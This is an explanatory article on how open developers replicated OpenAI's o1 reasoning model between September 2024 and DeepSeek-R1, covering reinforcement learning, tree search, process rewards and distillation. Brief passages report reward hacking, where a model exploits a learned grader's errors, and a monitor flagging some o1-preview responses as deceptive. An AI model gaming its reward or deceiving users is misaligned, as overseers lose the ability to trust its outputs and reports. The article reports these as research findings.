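# How quickly open developers replicated OpenAI's o1, from September 2024 to DeepSeek-R1

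## What OpenAI announced in September 2024 and what was already public

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from the scores they earn, but did not publish the details. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored about as well as o1 on competition mathematics and competitive programming. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. DeepSeek also published a paper on how it trained R1.

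The 130 days run from the announcement on 12 September. On that day customers could use only o1-preview, an earlier and weaker version of o1, and the smaller o1-mini. The full o1 came on 5 December, when OpenAI (2024) also updated its system card, a report on the model's training data and safety tests. R1 followed 46 days later. The 130-day count is the better measure of how long a secret method stays exclusive, since rivals had a target from the day of the announcement. Even that count may be too short, because DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before the announcement.

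### The basic concepts

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model given the question "What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5?" may continue with an answer or with another exam question, since both often follow such a question in ordinary text.

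A chain of thought is the working between the question and the answer. Asked for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, a model might write that 7 leaves remainder 2, that successive powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1 in a repeating cycle, and that 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. Each line the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can reach in small steps a result it would miss if it answered immediately. Large models need very little prompting to do this. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that a model with 540 billion parameters set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, when eight handwritten worked examples were placed before each question.

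Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example answers. Someone writes out the solution above, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce those words. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, say 16 of them, and each gets a score. The training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, so the model can learn solution steps that no person wrote down for it.

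A verifiable reward is a score that comes from an automatic check. For a math problem, a short program compares the final number with the correct answer and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the check runs the submitted code against test cases. Essays can't be checked this way, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an answer is. But the model being scored can learn to exploit the reward model's errors and earn high scores without giving better answers.

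If 11 of the 16 attempts at the remainder question end in the right number, the model's pass@1 on that question is 11/16, or 69%. Pass@1 on a whole test is the average of this figure over all the questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With c correct attempts among N, the usual estimate is 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/N. For k = 4 the example gives 1 − 5/1,820, or 99.7%, so a model that fails almost a third of the time looks close to perfect if it gets four tries and someone else picks out the right one. Majority voting needs no one who knows the answer, because it submits the most common final result from many attempts.

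Most early comparisons of reasoning models used the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), a competition for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily mark them. The exam had only two papers of 15 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and gaps of a few points between models mean little.

### What OpenAI disclosed

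OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), consists mostly of test results and describes the training in two short paragraphs. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm had taught the model to think productively with its chain of thought, in "a highly data-efficient training process". Through this training, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was not working. OpenAI also published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems. In these samples, the model proposes an idea, questions it, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries something else.

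OpenAI presented its main technical finding in two plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to think about each question (test-time compute). In both, accuracy rose smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. If ten times the compute added 15 points, for example, a hundred times would add about 30. The gains have to shrink as scores near 100%, but within the range OpenAI showed, more of either kind of compute raised accuracy. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pretraining, but did not say what they were.

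The scores were far above those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH (competition problems), pass@1 | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

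The running text of the post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, while the table gives 9.3%. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it is small compared with the gap to o1's 74.4%. The table's second row shows that letting GPT-4o answer 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score by about four points. The remaining gap of roughly 60 points came from something training had changed in the model, and more attempts by GPT-4o would not have closed it.

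OpenAI also used repeated sampling on top of o1. When it drew 1,000 answers per AIME question and ranked them with a "learned scoring function", the score rose to 93%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest conditions, with 50 submissions per problem. It earned 213 points when OpenAI selected the submissions using test cases and another learned scoring function, compared with an average of 156 for randomly chosen submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it reached 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold.

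Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm or say whether it rewarded the model for correct final answers, sound intermediate steps or high scores from another model. It also did not disclose which problems it trained the model on, how many there were, which base model it started from, how large that base model was, or how much compute the training took. The full o1 scored 30 points higher on AIME than o1-preview, and OpenAI did not say what had changed between them.

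The system card provided few of these missing details. OpenAI listed broad kinds of pretraining data without giving quantities: public web data and open datasets, with reasoning data and scientific literature among the key components; paywalled content and specialised archives obtained through partnerships; and custom datasets built in-house. The card's description of the reinforcement learning restated what was in the September post.

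OpenAI also withheld the raw chain of thought. Apart from the published samples, users saw only a model-written summary. On the day of release, the software developer Willison (2024) noted from the developer documentation, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that customers would pay for the hidden "reasoning tokens" without being able to read them. OpenAI advised setting aside around 25,000 of them for a request suited to the models. It allowed o1-preview up to 32,768 tokens of output and o1-mini up to 65,536, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. Outsiders could estimate from these figures roughly how long the chains could get.

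In the post, OpenAI explained why it hid the chain. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain to comply with its content policies. It also did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain. It said it had weighed user experience, the option of monitoring, and "competitive advantage".

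OpenAI did act on its monitoring argument. By December it had run an automatic monitor over about 100,000 o1-preview responses, which flagged 0.17% of them as deceptive. But that argument supports leaving the chain untrained. It justifies hiding the chain only if users should not read unfiltered text, a premise DeepSeek did not share when it later showed R1's chains in full. The commercial reason for hiding the chain does not depend on that premise. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on its model's reasoning. Such training is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger one. With enough raw chains from o1, a rival could have used plain supervised fine-tuning to copy much of what reinforcement learning had produced, without working out the reward. OpenAI made the same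 point in September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, writing that extracted reasoning can "help others reproduce the model's capabilities". It still protects exact reasoning traces, and in November 2026 it defended the practice on grounds of cyber safety in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

### What was already public

Nearly everything OpenAI named had a published precedent. The oldest method closely resembling o1's training is *STaR*, from Stanford and Google (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. The researchers discarded the attempts with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. For the questions the model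 had failed, they put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this loop approximates reinforcement learning. Write x for a question, y for its known answer, r for the model's reasoning and ŷ for the model's answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected total reward J changes with the model's parameters according to

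∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ],

where the sum runs over the questions, E is the average over the model's own attempts, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Following this gradient makes successful reasoning more probable, and failed attempts drop out of the sum, which is what the filter does. So the idea of rewarding a chain of thought by checking its final answer was in print two and a half years before o1.

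STaR's results gave companies little reason to commit their compute to the method. It used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and scored 10.7% on GSM8K, up from 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. It did much better on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where it nearly matched a model 30 times larger (72.5% to 73.0%). But the older GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on arithmetic. *Teaching AI to reason*, an article on the later boom, offers the general explanation that before 2023 each step of reasoning was so unreliable that long chains went wrong, leaving no nearly correct answers to reinforce. STaR also showed no sign of o1's long deliberation. Its GSM8K solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones a little over half the time, and usually fewer when the counts differed. Sampling more varied attempts produced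 more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on those made the model worse.

OpenAI had itself published a large study of that last problem, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people to label each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4, then used the labels to train a process reward model, which grades every step of a solution. They compared it with a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The GPT-4 model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH test set, beating both the answer-only model and majority voting, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI released the 800,000 labels.

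Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model against their grader, the part of the work that mattered most for o1. They wrote that doing so with reinforcement learning was "a natural next step" but intentionally not their focus. Hunter Lightman, the first author, later worked on o1. For an outside team in 2024, the paper was OpenAI's most visible public result on mathematical reasoning, and it found that grading each step of a solution worked better than grading only the final answer.

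The closest public match to the September announcement came from DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained heavily on mathematical web pages and applied reinforcement learning to its chains of thought, using about 144,000 questions. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO saves a great deal of memory and computation by dropping the second model and scoring each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question, 64 in this case. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

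With hindsight this looks like a small-scale rehearsal for R1, but there were important differences. The reward came from a learned reward model, although the labels used to train that model were based on checking final answers. Solutions were also limited to 1,024 tokens, about a twenty-fifth of what OpenAI would suggest reserving for o1's reasoning. That left no room for the model to try an approach, abandon it and start over, so training could not reward it for doing so. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the result of majority voting but left pass@k unchanged. They attributed the gain to the model becoming more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, rather than to better "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that the narrow set of questions and the simple sampling method explained this. Their proposals for doing better included tree search,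 which explores many branching partial solutions, and better process reward models. Step-level rewards had also beaten answer-level rewards in their experiments. Someone who had read the paper closely in September 2024 would have known the right algorithm, but would also have had several reasons to look elsewhere for what was missing.

Two papers from the summer of 2024 examined the other half of OpenAI's announcement, the gains from using more computing when answering. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from existing models and measured "coverage", also known as pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one answer solved. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, much like the curves OpenAI would show two months later. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs,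 an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

That second figure counts as performance only because unit tests can show which attempt worked. Without an automatic check, the gain nearly disappeared. Meta's small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from selecting an answer by majority voting or with a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. This is strong evidence for the value of automatic checking. It also suggests using the checker during training to find the rare good attempts, so that the model produces them more often afterwards, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

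Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of computing to answer a question. Working with one of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH problems, they compared search guided by a process reward model with a method in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer. Revision suited easier questions, where a first attempt is often nearly right, while harder ones tended to need many separate attempts or search. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the results of plain repeated sampling with about a quarter of the computing. On problems the small model could sometimes solve, extra computing at answer time could let it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the extra computing helped very little, and more pretraining was more effective.

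The sequential revisions in this study are the closest published equivalent to o1's self-correction. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to produce them because, they noted, even strong proprietary models lacked the ability. They did not use reinforcement learning for this, and the model did not control when it revised. They also found OpenAI's released step labels largely useless for their purpose. A reward model trained on those labels was easy to exploit, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and theirs came from PaLM 2.

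### How much the post gave away

Comments by OpenAI staff suggested that much about o1 remained undisclosed. On release day Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on o1 and was first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, expressed amazement that the small o1-mini scored above 60% on AIME. He added, "Obviously I cannot spill the secret" (reposted in Willison, 2024). In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's Noam Brown recalled years of research, much of it unsuccessful, and said that "the actual path to get here was never clear". Lightman said in the same interview that he had been less convinced than Brown at the start. When R1 was released, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described a field that had until then lacked a clear founding paper and had to rely on "potentially misleading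 blog posts".

Still, a careful reader could infer a lot about the method from the announcement. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as the source of the gains. The headline score of 74.4% was for a single attempt, which suggested that o1 explored within one long text and did not need an outside program to search and select. OpenAI said the model had learned to correct mistakes and change approach, so nobody had to write rules for this. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, and faded in ordinary writing, where it cannot, a pattern that fits training with a verifiable reward. Wei's remark about o1-mini also indicated that the method did not depend on an especially large model.

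None of this showed what reward OpenAI had used, and the available clues conflicted. "Reinforcement learning" could mean filtering and fine-tuning in the manner of STaR, rewards from a process reward model, training on the results of a tree search, or checking only the final answer. The post mentioned a learned scoring function twice, each time next to an impressive result. The most prominent papers, including OpenAI's own, favoured grading steps over grading answers. A team that knew these papers would reasonably have tried the more elaborate methods first. R1 later used simple automatic checks for mathematics and code, without step grading or tree search.

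OpenAI's post disclosed the idea behind o1 but mostly withheld the details needed to reproduce it. The idea was still very valuable to other laboratories. Before September 2024, a laboratory considering using a lot of compute for reinforcement learning on chains of thought could draw on a GSM8K score of 10.7% and a five-point gain on MATH. Afterwards it knew that the approach worked, how large the gains were, and that accuracy kept rising as training continued. It no longer had to go through the doubt that Brown and Lightman described. There were also few candidates for the reward, and a team could test each of them on mathematics problems with known answers. Willison wrote on the first day that he expected other laboratories and the open-weight community to start replicating some of the results.

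OpenAI had not disclosed how strong its base model was or how much training separated the scores of 9.3% and 74.4%. A team whose first attempt failed therefore could not tell from the post whether it had picked the wrong reward, started from too weak a model, or stopped training too soon.

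## The first open attempts, October to December 2024

Outside teams started trying to replicate o1 as soon as OpenAI announced it, and they published the first reports in October 2024. OpenAI had not said what it rewarded in training, so each team had to start by guessing.

Many suspected that o1 used tree search over branching partial solutions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, combined learning with this kind of search, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *O1-CODER* that o1 was "clearly influenced by AlphaGo". Process reward models, which OpenAI's own research had favoured, were also attractive because a search needs a way to tell which branches are promising. Other teams supposed that a model only needed to imitate long worked solutions that included mistakes. The simplest guess was that OpenAI let the model write freely, checked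 the final answer, and reinforced the attempts that got it right. DeepSeek later trained R1 on mathematics this way, but none of the attempts described below used this method.

### Tree search and step grading on one problem

*Marco-o1* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's international e-commerce division, illustrated its search with a school word problem. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the value of the house by 150%. How much profit does he make? The increase is 150% of the purchase price, or $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. A tempting mistake is to apply the increase to the whole $130,000, which gives a house worth $325,000 and a profit of $195,000.

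A tree search breaks the solution into steps. Suppose the model first writes that Josh spent $130,000, then generates two possible next steps. Step A computes the increase as $120,000, and step B computes the new value as $325,000. A process reward model scores each new step, given the question and the steps before it. A good reward model might give A 0.9 and B 0.1, and the program would drop B. Beam search keeps only the few highest-scoring steps at each level. A check on the final answer would give no signal until the model had written "$195,000", and would not show which step was wrong.

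The grader is trained on labeled steps. People can label them, as they did for OpenAI's 800,000 labels, or a program can have the model finish the solution several times from each step and use the fraction of correct answers as the label. If six of eight continuations from A reach the correct answer, $70,000, and none from B do, A is labeled 0.75 and B is labeled 0. These labels cost less than human ones but are noisy, since a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

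Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, keeps both branches and decides how much effort each deserves. It repeats four operations: selecting a branch, adding new steps to it, evaluating the result, and passing the evaluation back up the tree. A common rule selects the step a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward from that step so far, P(a) is the probability the model gave it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.

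Suppose the model assigns P = 0.6 to B, the mistake, and P = 0.4 to A, with c = 1. On the first visit (N = 1), neither step has any reward yet, so B's value is 0.6 and A's is 0.4, and the search tries B. The model finishes the solution from B, reaches $195,000, and gets a reward of 0. On the second visit, B's value has fallen to 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.42 and A's has risen to 0.57, so the search tries A. That solution reaches $70,000 and gets a reward of 1. A's value is then 1.35 and B's is 0.52, and most later visits go to A.

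The reward here came from the known answer. A new question has no known answer, so the program needs another source of reward, such as a value model trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

### Using search to build training data

The first detailed report came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described their work from 12 September to 8 October in *O1 Replication Journey*. They said they wanted to publish failures as well as successes to "reduce the total collective cost of trial-and-error in the world", and that matching o1 was not their goal.

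Qin and colleagues began with the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published, which ranged from 510 tokens for a safety question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem. Harder problems had longer chains. They concluded from the way o1 changed course within these chains that a model should learn from the whole exploration, including errors and recoveries. They called this "journey learning", in contrast to "shortcut learning" from clean solutions.

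Hardly any such text existed, so the team looked for ways to produce it. They considered having two models debate, having one model choose when to backtrack, and asking people to write down everything they thought, but they worked mainly on tree search. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B, the model DeepSeek had published in February, to write solutions in numbered steps. With three continuations per step and ten levels, the last level alone would have 3^10 = 59,049 steps, so they needed a grader to prune the tree. They first used Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, but found it unreliable on hard problems and switched to OpenAI's o1-mini. A program then went through the pruned tree, entering some wrong branches on purpose before returning to the right path. It joined the steps and the grader's explanations of the errors into one text. Models trained on this raw text did poorly, so the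 team had GPT-4o rewrite it to read smoothly.

This process produced 327 training examples. On 500 problems from MATH, a model trained on them scored 47.0%, compared with 38.6% for one trained on clean solutions from the same trees. With a second starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. Qin and colleagues called journey learning "the most crucial component of O1 technology that we have successfully decoded".

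The evidence for that is thin. DeepSeek's own fine-tuned version of the same base model had scored 46.8% on the full MATH test without any journeys, and o1-preview scored 85.5%. Some of the eight-point gain may also have come from GPT-4o. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) attributed the self-reflection in the project's sample outputs to GPT-4o's rewriting. The team did try learning from final answers, in a last stage that trained the model to prefer its own right solutions to its wrong ones. This stage used a fixed set of answer pairs, not continuing reinforcement learning, and added only 0.2 and 1.2 points. A reader in October 2024 could easily have concluded that checking final answers would not help much.

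Zhao and colleagues used search both to make training data and to answer questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model, on 60,266 examples. About 45,000 came from Open-O1, a public collection of long solutions of unclear origin, and they generated 10,000 with Monte Carlo tree search. They tested the model on MGSM, a set of school word problems translated into several languages.

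| Version | MGSM, English | MGSM, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| After fine-tuning, no search | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| Search over whole steps | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Search over 64-token pieces | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| Search over 32-token pieces | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Fine-tuning alone helped little in English and worsened results in Chinese, probably because the long solutions were in English. Search helped in both languages, but its reward was the model's own confidence. For each token, the program compared the model's probability for the chosen token with those of the five most likely tokens, then averaged the result over the continuation. A mistake could therefore earn a high reward if the model was confident in it. In the house problem, the search over whole steps rewarded applying the 150% to the wrong amount and settled on $195,000. The search over 32-token pieces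 found the correct answer, $70,000, but did worse than the whole-step search on the English test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the results had "significant randomness" and that they could not say which version was best.

The Marco-o1 paper also acknowledged that the model fell short of o1, and MGSM was too easy to show otherwise. Its base model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, already solved 84% of the English problems on the first attempt and 96% at least once in 32 attempts. The search mostly helped find answers that the base model could already produce.

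O1-Coder, from Beijing Jiaotong University, had the most elaborate plan. Zhang and colleagues proposed to train a model to write test cases, then use Monte Carlo tree search to generate programs with their reasoning. They would fine-tune on the successful examples and train a process reward model on the search results. Reinforcement learning would follow, with a reward that combined the process reward model's grades for each reasoning step with the test results. The improved model would then generate new data for another round.

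The report had results only for the early parts, and none for the reinforcement-learning step, which Zhang and colleagues called "the most crucial". A test generator built on a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote tests that agreed with the reference programs 80.8% of the time, and 89.2% after a second round of training. Prompting Qwen2.5 models to plan in pseudocode, the form of reasoning the search would explore, lowered pass@1 on simple Python tasks for three of the four models tested. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. But when the plan was sound, the final code was more often correct, and Zhang and colleagues expected training to improve the plans.

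### The December roadmap

By December there were enough projects for Zeng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to write a survey. Their roadmap divided replicating o1 into four parts: giving a model human-like reasoning habits, designing a reward, searching for good solutions, and learning from what the search finds. They built no model of their own.

They thought OpenAI had more likely graded individual steps than final answers in mathematics and code, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, and a single score at the end of a very long chain gives little information about which parts helped. They expected OpenAI to have used either repeated sampling with selection or a true tree search during training, because plain sampling seemed too inefficient for chains of that length. They also cited an earlier comparison on GSM8K and MATH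 in which repeated filtering and fine-tuning had beaten Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). These were reasonable readings of the published evidence, but DeepSeek trained R1 with plain sampling and rewarded only the final result in mathematics and code.

Zeng and colleagues did better on how o1 answers a question. They argued that it probably revises its work within one long text instead of using tree search, because o1's published samples looked that way and a search guided by an imperfect reward model can give worse results as it expands. R1 also works within a single text.

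Of the ten open projects that Zeng and colleagues compared, five used some form of tree search and three used a process reward model. One of the ten, *OpenR* (2024), was an October framework designed to replicate and extend o1's reasoning. It combined step-level rewards with Monte Carlo tree search at answer time. None of the ten used PPO or GRPO with a check on the final answer as the only reward. Search was slow. In one project that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, it took up most of a training run that lasted up to a week on a single data-centre GPU.

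### Copying o1 through its API

In November the Shanghai Jiao Tong team switched from trees to distillation in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024). The researchers collected tens of thousands of long solutions through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, to imitate them. They used no reward model, search or reinforcement learning.

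*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* did not fully disclose how the team produced its training examples. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning to prevent others from training on it, and the team did not obtain the hidden text. According to Zeng and colleagues, the team prompted o1-mini to expand its own summarised solutions into full reasoning. The examples were therefore reconstructions, written by a model that could already produce such reasoning.

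The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini in the team's tests. A lead of one problem is well within chance, and 13 out of 30 is 43.3%, slightly below the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview as an average over many attempts. It is safer to say that the model roughly equalled o1-preview. It scored far below o1-mini, the model it learned from. As Zeng and colleagues pointed out, o1-mini also beats o1-preview on AIME, so the result does not show that the fine-tuned model surpassed o1-mini.

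This was still by far the strongest result of any attempt described here, and it came from the simplest method. Some of the difference came from the base model, which was ten times the size of the one used in the first part of the project. Another project, *Slow Thinking with LLMs*, reported similar gains from distilling a few thousand examples from two Chinese reasoning models released that November. OpenAI had made copying harder by hiding the chain of thought, but customers could still get useful training data out of o1-mini within about ten weeks of its release. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models too.

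The Shanghai team published the result partly as a warning that other groups were distilling o1 without disclosing it, which made their scores look like progress in understanding the method. A distilled model remains limited by the model it copies, and a field that relies on copying does not learn how to build a better model than the original. The team was particularly concerned that researchers might learn to collect outputs from a stronger system without ever working out from first principles how to build one. Its own experience supports this, since after successfully copying o1-mini it knew no more about what OpenAI had rewarded than it had in October.

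### How the guesses held up

DeepSeek had also tried the complicated methods, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. It described early failures with both in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, because labels from models were not reliable enough and people cannot label at the scale required. Third, a model trained against a learned grader learns to exploit the grader's errors, a failure called reward hacking. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes extra computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such graders useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. That fits the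 results of Lightman and colleagues and Snell and colleagues, who had used graders only in these ways. Much of the enthusiasm in late 2024 rested on the assumption that a grader that judged answers well would also provide a good training reward.

For tree search, DeepSeek had its model mark reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers with the help of a value model, trained both models on the results, and repeated the cycle. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, far more options than the legal moves in a Go or chess position. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guides every step, so its errors affect the whole search, and DeepSeek could not train it well enough for the cycle to keep producing improvements.

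Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek explained that success is especially hard to predict from a partial solution when a model writes long chains of thought, because the model may later reverse what it wrote early on. On the house problem, a model might first compute $325,000, then correct this by applying the 150% only to the purchase price, and finish with the right answer of $70,000. A value model given only the first half would predict failure, and a strict step grader would penalise the mistake. A check on the final answer gives the solution full marks, so the model can learn to go back and correct its mistakes.

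DeepSeek, a well-equipped team, found these methods not worth the cost at large scale, but added that its failures did not prove the methods incapable of producing good reasoning models. Moonshot, another Chinese company, also rejected tree search. After R1's release, *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, dated February 2025, still called o1's techniques "largely a mystery" and included search-based decoding among its proposals for an open counterpart.

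OpenAI's secrecy therefore led outsiders to do a good deal of misdirected work. If o1's training resembled R1's, OpenAI could probably have spared these teams most of their work on search trees, graders and pseudocode by stating in one sentence that it rewarded correct final answers and used no search. DeepSeek misdirected some work too, but it had the resources to test the complicated methods, drop them and carry on.

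The university teams might not have succeeded even if they had known. DeepSeek's first experiments with plain reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve results on AIME. DeepSeek did get a clear gain with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before there was any o1 output to learn from. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The run took about 10,000 training updates, far more training than any of the academic projects described here reported.

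## The preview models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5

While university teams were building search trees, three Chinese companies were training their own reasoning models. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each unveiled one between 16 and 28 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. All three reported mathematics scores close to or above those of o1-preview. Google unveiled a reasoning model in December. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, which scored about as well as the full o1.

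### Three models in under two weeks

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up best known for its chatbot Kimi, was the first of the three to launch a model, releasing the mathematics model k0-math on 16 November. Moonshot told Global Times that k0-math had beaten o1-mini and o1-preview on Chinese entrance exams and introductory competition problems (*Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series*, 2024). It did less well on harder problems, reaching 83% of o1-mini's best score on AIME, according to TMTPost's *Kimi Unveils New Math Reasoning Model, Rivals OpenAI's o1 Series* (2024). If that best score was the 63.6% that Moonshot later listed for o1-mini, k0-math solved about 53% of the problems. Moonshot published neither weights nor a paper for k0-math.

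DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview four days later, on 20 November. Its launch post, reproduced in Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*, advertised "o1-preview-level performance" and promised open models soon. At first the model was available only in DeepSeek's web chat, with a limit of 50 messages a day, and DeepSeek gave no details of the training. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article on the launch, said the base model was smaller than DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on AIME, MATH and Codeforces but scored lower on graduate-level science, a second coding test and logic puzzles. Like OpenAI, DeepSeek plotted accuracy against thinking time. On AIME, accuracy rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

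DeepSeek showed users the whole chain of thought, so from November anyone could collect the kind of text that OpenAI was hiding. The *Slow Thinking with LLMs* project collected such text from R1-Lite-Preview and from Alibaba's new QwQ-32B-Preview.

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ's weights straight away, under a permissive licence. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, linked to the announcement on 27 November, while the team's own download listing, *QwQ* (2024), is dated 28 November, which time zones could explain. The model has 32.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*, and Willison found a version that took up only 20 gigabytes. Alibaba published no research paper with it, as ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted, so outsiders could run QwQ and read its reasoning but not learn how Alibaba had trained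 it.

| Model | Announced | Days after o1-preview | Parameters | What outsiders got | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sept 2024 | 0 | Undisclosed | Chat and API | 44.6% | 85.5% |
| k0-math | 16 Nov 2024 | 65 | Undisclosed | No weights or paper | About 53% (estimate) | Above o1-preview |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | Under 236 billion | Chat | 52.5% | 91.6% |
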